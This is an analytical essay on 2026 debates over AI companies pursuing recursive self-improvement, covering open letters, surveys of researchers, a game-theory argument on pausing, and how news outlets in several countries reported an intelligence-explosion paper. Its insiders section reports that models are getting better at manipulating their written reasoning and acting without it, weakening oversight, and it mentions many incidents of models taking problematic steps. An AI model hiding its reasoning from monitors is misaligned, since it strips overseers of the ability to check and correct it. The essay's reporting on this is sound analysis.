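Perrigo (2026) pointed out in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to automate AI research while warning about the dangers. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. It has put less effort into making its models better at mathematics research because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

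OpenAI published the essay three days after it released GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) remarked that OpenAI had published the case for slowing down alongside numbers that went against it.

The sharpest attack came on 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, promoted an open statement against the company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates, and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. They want to curb Anthropic's political influence and "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance".

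Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of having "two faces". He said its executives warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that recursive self-improvement is the company's "competitive advantage". The institute also says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned promises to pause unsafe development. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

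The charge of inconsistency is fair, and it applies to OpenAI as well. But the companies' inconsistency doesn't show that the scientists are wrong. It is a better reason to doubt that either company would stop without a law, since a company that has dropped one promise to pause could drop another.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious of the idea itself. He calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public. Predicting that AI will soon improve itself can attract investors as well as frighten legislators.

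However, the paper lists the systems' failings and suggests that governments audit the companies and limit their progress, which would be strange in an advertisement. Seventeen authors have no listed or reported job at an AI company to protect. They may have other interests, since policy organisations that study AI risk gain attention and funding when people worry about it.

A company might still welcome costly rules if they hurt its competitors more. The Chinese commentary account 底线思维 (2026) made this argument against Pachocki's essay in *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' theory scare us"). It said that third-party audits, mandatory standards and international coordination would turn the leading companies' position into law, and that a follower who slows down will never catch up.

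This depends on how a government designs the rules. If everyone had to work at half speed, followers would take twice as long to reach the leader's present position. But Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing rules mainly to the most capable companies. If only the leaders had to slow down, followers would catch up sooner. The objection is stronger against rules with large fixed costs. A $10 million audit would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up.

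底线思维 also finds a contradiction in Pachocki's plan. He admits that people are becoming less able to monitor how models reason, yet he wants to build an automated researcher to help solve alignment. That means relying on one system nobody fully understands to explain another. Pachocki argues that safety methods have usually come out of work on capabilities. For example, human feedback was essential to training the first AI assistants, and better reasoning models made it possible to monitor how a model reasons. Those examples support studying more capable models, but they don't show that a company has to build them as fast as it can.

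### What insiders know, and why they can't stop alone

Company scientists can see problems that outsiders can't. Pachocki's essay explains one of them in detail. OpenAI's main way of checking its models' behaviour is to read the reasoning they write down while working. It avoids training the models on whether this reasoning looks acceptable, because that could teach them to hide bad intentions. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

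- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Newer models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

This is useful testimony, because a company has little to gain from announcing that its main safety check is getting worse. Pachocki's expectation of recursive self-improvement is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see the internal results behind it. The same problem affects the September paper, whose figure for the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes comes from a report that Clark co-wrote. Experts in a small field can hardly avoid citing their own work, but Clark's signature adds no independent support for that figure.

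The authors' other defence is that no company can safely slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. According to its page, the statement has 1,171 signatories, including Pachocki, Clark, Song and Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number above 1,200 the day after publication.

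Whether this is a good excuse depends on what the companies want. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to study whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. A simple example illustrates this choice with made-up scores for how good one company considers each outcome.

| | Rival waits | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 1 |
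| Company starts | 8 | 4 |

This company is afraid of its own technology, so it prefers to wait if its rival waits. If the rival starts, the company faces the danger anyway, so it would rather start than fall behind as well. With these scores, it should wait only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to wait. Two such companies could both start even though both would prefer that neither did.

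For a company that thinks winning is worth the risk, the 8 becomes a 12. That company does better by starting, regardless of what its rival does, and only an enforceable rule would stop it.

A public warning can help in the first case, because each company learns from it that its rivals are frightened too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, saying it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. In the second case, a warning helps only if it leads to a law.

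Some people in Washington think competition with China rules out a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Treasury replied, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Connor Martin similarly argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

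Even in the first case, the defence explains why a company might not stop, but not why it has to go as fast as its rivals on every project. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some training in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, so they had at least a little room to slow down.

### How many researchers agree

The Future of Life Institute says that "experts agree" about the danger of pursuing recursive self-improvement at breakneck speed. The introduction to Ramez Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published the day before the September warning, describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers. The surveys show more mixed views.

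For the largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the few powerful voices that dominate the public debate represent the field. Tech Brew (2025) gave the number as 4,260 and reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

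One question was "What worries you most about AI?" According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers did not support the idea that an existential threat was researchers' main concern. But people can name only one or two top worries, so someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance of ending in disaster might still have answered "misinformation", because it was already happening. The researchers also answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models and before AI wrote most of the code at frontier companies.

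A newer survey suggests that opinion has moved. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. How well this result represents the whole field depends on who answered. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want longer safety tests with people who want a ban, and either group might be thinking of job losses or cyberattacks instead of an intelligence explosion.

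For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The definition they were given covered any AI system that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which is much less than full automation.

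The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. People who had thought about the subject, and perhaps worried about it, were therefore more likely to take part. Eleven of the 25 were current or former scientists at frontier companies.

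People can also consider automated research a serious risk without expecting an intelligence explosion. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing limits on compute. At least 11 participants must have raised such doubts and also called automated research one of the gravest risks. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

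Scientists at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company scientist attributed the difference to company scientists watching progress from the inside, where objections had repeatedly turned out to be false. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join the companies, and that companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate. Academics have pressures of their own, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

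The interviewees also disagreed about red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Some thought a precise limit would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Almost all favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. If other researchers share these views, Chan and colleagues' first priority, letting governments see what is happening inside the companies, has much wider support than their proposed limits.

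## How the press in different countries told the story

Few people outside AI will read the paper, so most who know about the warning know it from the news. The stories mostly got the facts right. When they made mistakes, they usually left out a condition in a calculation or a hedge in a forecast, and the headlines were worse than the articles.

### The first two days

The American news site Axios published Olson's story on 28 September at exactly 11 a.m. Washington time. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg ran theirs the same day, so journalists had probably seen the paper in advance. The Next Web, a technology news site, published Stan's story that evening.

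Stan repeated the Journal's report that Dawn Song has a position at Meta, which the paper does not mention. Bloomberg also included Meta among the companies. Olson named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the companies shown in the paper's list of authors.

The story reached Seoul about nine hours after Axios published it. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, 정 (2026) told readers of the Korean site iNews24 that AI might escape human control and that the worst outcome could be human extinction. The article repeated Song's remark to the Journal that people now need AI to monitor AI agents' work because human ability alone is not enough.

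An hour later, IT之家 in China relayed Bloomberg's report in *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026). In Romania, HotNews published Jucan's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (2026) before noon on the 29th.

### The October wave in China

Hinton posted about the idea of an intelligence explosion on 3 October, and longer Chinese articles appeared around the same time. DeepTech深科技 published *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) on 4 October, and 梦瑶 covered the paper for the technology outlet QbitAI on 5 October in *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文* (2026). 董's article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn cites Hinton's post directly, but it is less clear whether the post prompted the other two.

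These were explainers rather than news stories, and they covered much more of the argument. All three explained the returns to research effort, which the first-day stories from Axios, iNews24 and IT之家 did not mention. DeepTech深科技 also went beyond the paper, citing OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

董 and 梦瑶 probably share a source, or one drew on the other. Both say that no number of AI agents could shorten a three-month training run to five minutes, an example that isn't in the paper. Both also list the same four obstacles, which differ slightly from the paper's four because they count compute and data separately and leave out tasks that are hard to automate.

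There was less original reporting than the number of articles suggests, because IT之家 was relaying Bloomberg and 정's only interview material came from the Journal. Even extensive original coverage would show only that editors thought the story would interest readers, not that it had changed any government's position.

### What the headlines put first

| Story | Headline or its opening, in English | What the article opens with |
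|---|---|---|
| Olson, Axios | "AI pioneers warn of an 'intelligence explosion'" | Researchers at three named companies |
| Stan, The Next Web | "Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion" | Researchers, including two company scientists |
| 정, iNews24 | "The age of AI developing AI" | Loss of control and extinction |
| IT之家 | "More than 20 industry leaders warn of 'intelligence explosion'" | Company executives calling for oversight |
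| Jucan, HotNews | "'AI godfathers' are worried" | Two "godfathers" and company executives telling governments to prepare |
| DeepTech深科技 | "A year of AI progress may be compressed into five weeks" | An old theoretical risk returning to public attention |
| 梦瑶, QbitAI | "Hinton has published a first RSI paper" | Humanity perhaps on the eve of an explosion |
| 董, Wallstreetcn | "'AI godfather' Hinton's first RSI paper" | AI's share of research rising from 1% to 26% |

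Most of the headlines lead with the people who signed, a natural choice because their names are the newest thing about the warning. The argument had been public since at least March 2025. But leading with them encourages readers to judge the claim by who made it, and several of those people's own companies supplied the evidence.

By October the press was treating the paper as Hinton's, though he is fifth of its 22 authors. None of the articles by Olson, 정, IT之家, 董 and 梦瑶 names the first two, Alan Chan and Christoph Winter, or mentions that they are researchers in AI policy and law.

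董's and 梦瑶's headlines also changed the subject slightly by saying the paper was about RSI, or recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues use that term only in the titles of two works in their reference list. They write about an intelligence explosion, which is a narrower idea, since AI can help build its successors without causing one. Olson also conflated the two, reporting that the authors were uncertain about "RSI" when they were uncertain whether automating research would cause an explosion.

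IT之家's headline called the group "industry leaders", a poor description because only five of the 22 authors had known posts at AI companies. Its first sentence said that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had jointly urged policymakers to act. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reported, but readers could easily have taken this for a joint statement by the four companies.

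### Five weeks, with and without the conditions

The most widely repeated estimate in October was that a year's worth of AI progress might take five weeks. The calculation behind it depends on three conditions, and the table shows which of them the press reported.

| Where the figure appears | Full automation | Returns stay the same | No other bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson ("a matter of weeks") | No | No | No |
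| DeepTech深科技, headline | No | No | No |
| DeepTech深科技, article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 梦瑶, article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 董, headline | No | No | No |
| 董, summary above the article | Yes | No | No |
| 董, article | Yes | Yes | No |

Olson did at least write "in one scenario", and listed the possible bottlenecks further down. 董 also described bottlenecks later in the article, so a patient reader could work out the missing condition, though not from the headline alone.

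A sober tone did not reliably mean accuracy in this coverage. QbitAI's article, by 梦瑶, is breathless and full of jokes and exclamations, but it gives all three conditions and also warns against an easy misreading of the workforce figure. A million AI researchers would not make research a thousand times faster than a thousand people could, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips.

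Both 董 and 梦瑶 call five weeks an "extreme" case. This is too cautious, because five weeks is the middle case in Chan and colleagues' model, calculated from the average of three central estimates. The figure is doubtful because of the conditions it depends on, not because it lies at the far end of a forecast.

The three October articles also give the central estimates of the returns, 1.2 to 1.9, without the 90% intervals. Two of the three intervals extend below 1. The authors put the intervals in a note at the back of the paper and described the uncertainty in the main text only as "substantial", so they are partly to blame for the omission.

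According to 董's headline, humanity's window may also not have long left. This reads like a countdown, but the paper gives no date for the window closing. It calculates that the five-week pace would arrive about 17 months after full automation. If full automation came in mid-2028, which is an example and not the paper's prediction, that pace would arrive in late 2029. The time to prepare could still be short, because governments work slowly and some safeguards take years to build.

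The summary above 董's article goes further, saying that Chan and colleagues warn humanity will face a systematic loss of control unless regulators act before the compute bottleneck is broken. Chan and colleagues say only that a loss of control could happen, and they call the evidence on compute mixed.

### A forecast for 2028 that lost its hedge

Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Stan kept the word "tentative" and changed "will" to "could". DeepTech深科技 also reported that the authors consider the forecast preliminary, and said it applied only to some projects.

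정's Korean article presents the forecast as the researchers' own judgement. It says they think most complex AI research projects that now take people months could be automated within two years. The article gets the date about right and keeps "could", but it omits that the forecast comes from extending a recent trend. Without that information, readers can't consider how long the trend will last and can only trust or distrust the researchers' opinion.

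The paper itself leaves out the 50% success rate behind the trend, so reporters could hardly have mentioned it.

Descriptions of Anthropic's 26% figure changed in similar ways. Stan described it as work done with "light" human supervision, which is close enough to "high-level". 董 wrote that the share was growing geometrically, but the paper gives only two figures for it, which aren't enough to show that the growth was geometric. If the share had kept multiplying 26-fold every five months, AI would have been doing all of Anthropic's research by about the end of October.

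梦瑶 handled the figure best, warning that it did not mean Claude had automated a quarter of all research at Anthropic. 梦瑶 also reported Anthropic's caution that Claude did not yet work fully unsupervised in any type of R&D the company assessed.

董 and 梦瑶 both report that, according to the paper, OpenAI's systems could by September often complete research tasks that take staff days. That claim comes from GovAI's plain-language summary, where Chan and colleagues write that OpenAI reported systems "routinely" doing this. The paper says more cautiously that the best systems complete tasks that take experts "hours to days". The paper's wording is better, since people still had to step in during more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

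### Extinction and resident supervisors

The paper mentions extinction in only one clause, as the most extreme of several outcomes that might follow a loss of control, and pairs it with the "marginalization" of humanity. Stan reported both words and the qualification. 정 put extinction in the first paragraph, left out marginalization, and wrote that an intelligence explosion will occur if things go on as they are. Olson, IT之家, 董 and 梦瑶 didn't mention extinction.

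It is hard to say which choice served readers better. Leaving out the worst outcome hides something 22 prominent researchers were willing to put their names to, but leading with it gives most of the attention to the part of the paper with the least evidence and crowds out the parts a government could act on this year.

정 also reported that the researchers had proposed that regulators station supervisors inside the companies. The paper's proposal is more tentative and also allows for private auditors. That difference is significant for a Korean reader wondering whether the researchers want the state inside private laboratories. 董 came closer to the paper, writing that governments should consider an embedded model like the American nuclear regulator's.

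### Who reported the doubts

Axios deserves the most credit among the short news stories. Under the label "Reality check", Olson wrote that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, and that limits on computing, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent one. But the story contradicts itself, because a few paragraphs earlier it reports the authors as saying that self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion, when they say "could".

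Olson also connected the warning to recent news. Axios had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known real-world harm. This made the warning feel more immediate, but the incidents are evidence about control of AI models and have little bearing on whether AI progress will accelerate.

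Neither 정 nor IT之家 named any of the obstacles to an intelligence explosion. IT之家 did quote the authors' sentence that "preliminary evidence" suggests an explosion is possible, so its readers could at least see how firm the evidence is.

The October articles all said that an explosion had not been shown to be under way. 梦瑶 made a joke of this, inviting readers to conclude that the explosion had started (crying) and then telling them that the paper doesn't support that (laughing). Both 梦瑶 and 董 wrote that productivity gains from AI had not "clearly" crossed the threshold for an explosion. The authors think the gains have not reached it, but that those from the newest systems are probably getting close. The Chinese wording makes the present sound more alarming than the paper does, and it omits that the newest systems are probably nearing the threshold, which is the reason to worry about next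 year.

The October articles were more careful about the size of the automated workforce than the first reports in English. Olson and Stan both wrote that a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reached expert level. 董, 梦瑶 and DeepTech深科技 also gave the other condition, that expert-level systems must cost about as much to run as today's.

### Only the authors' voices

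Apart from quotations from the paper, the articles by Olson, 정, IT之家, 董 and 梦瑶 include comments on the subject only from Song and Hinton, who are both among the paper's authors. None of the five articles quotes an official or an outside scientist, so any doubts readers saw in them came from the paper's authors.

This coverage left out the most important objection to the five-week figure. When Ho and Whitfill correct for a fixed supply of chips, there is no explosion. An economist who knew the work behind the figure could have told reporters this. The authors concede the problem only in the supplementary pages and don't quantify it, so a reporter on a deadline would have needed someone else to point it out.
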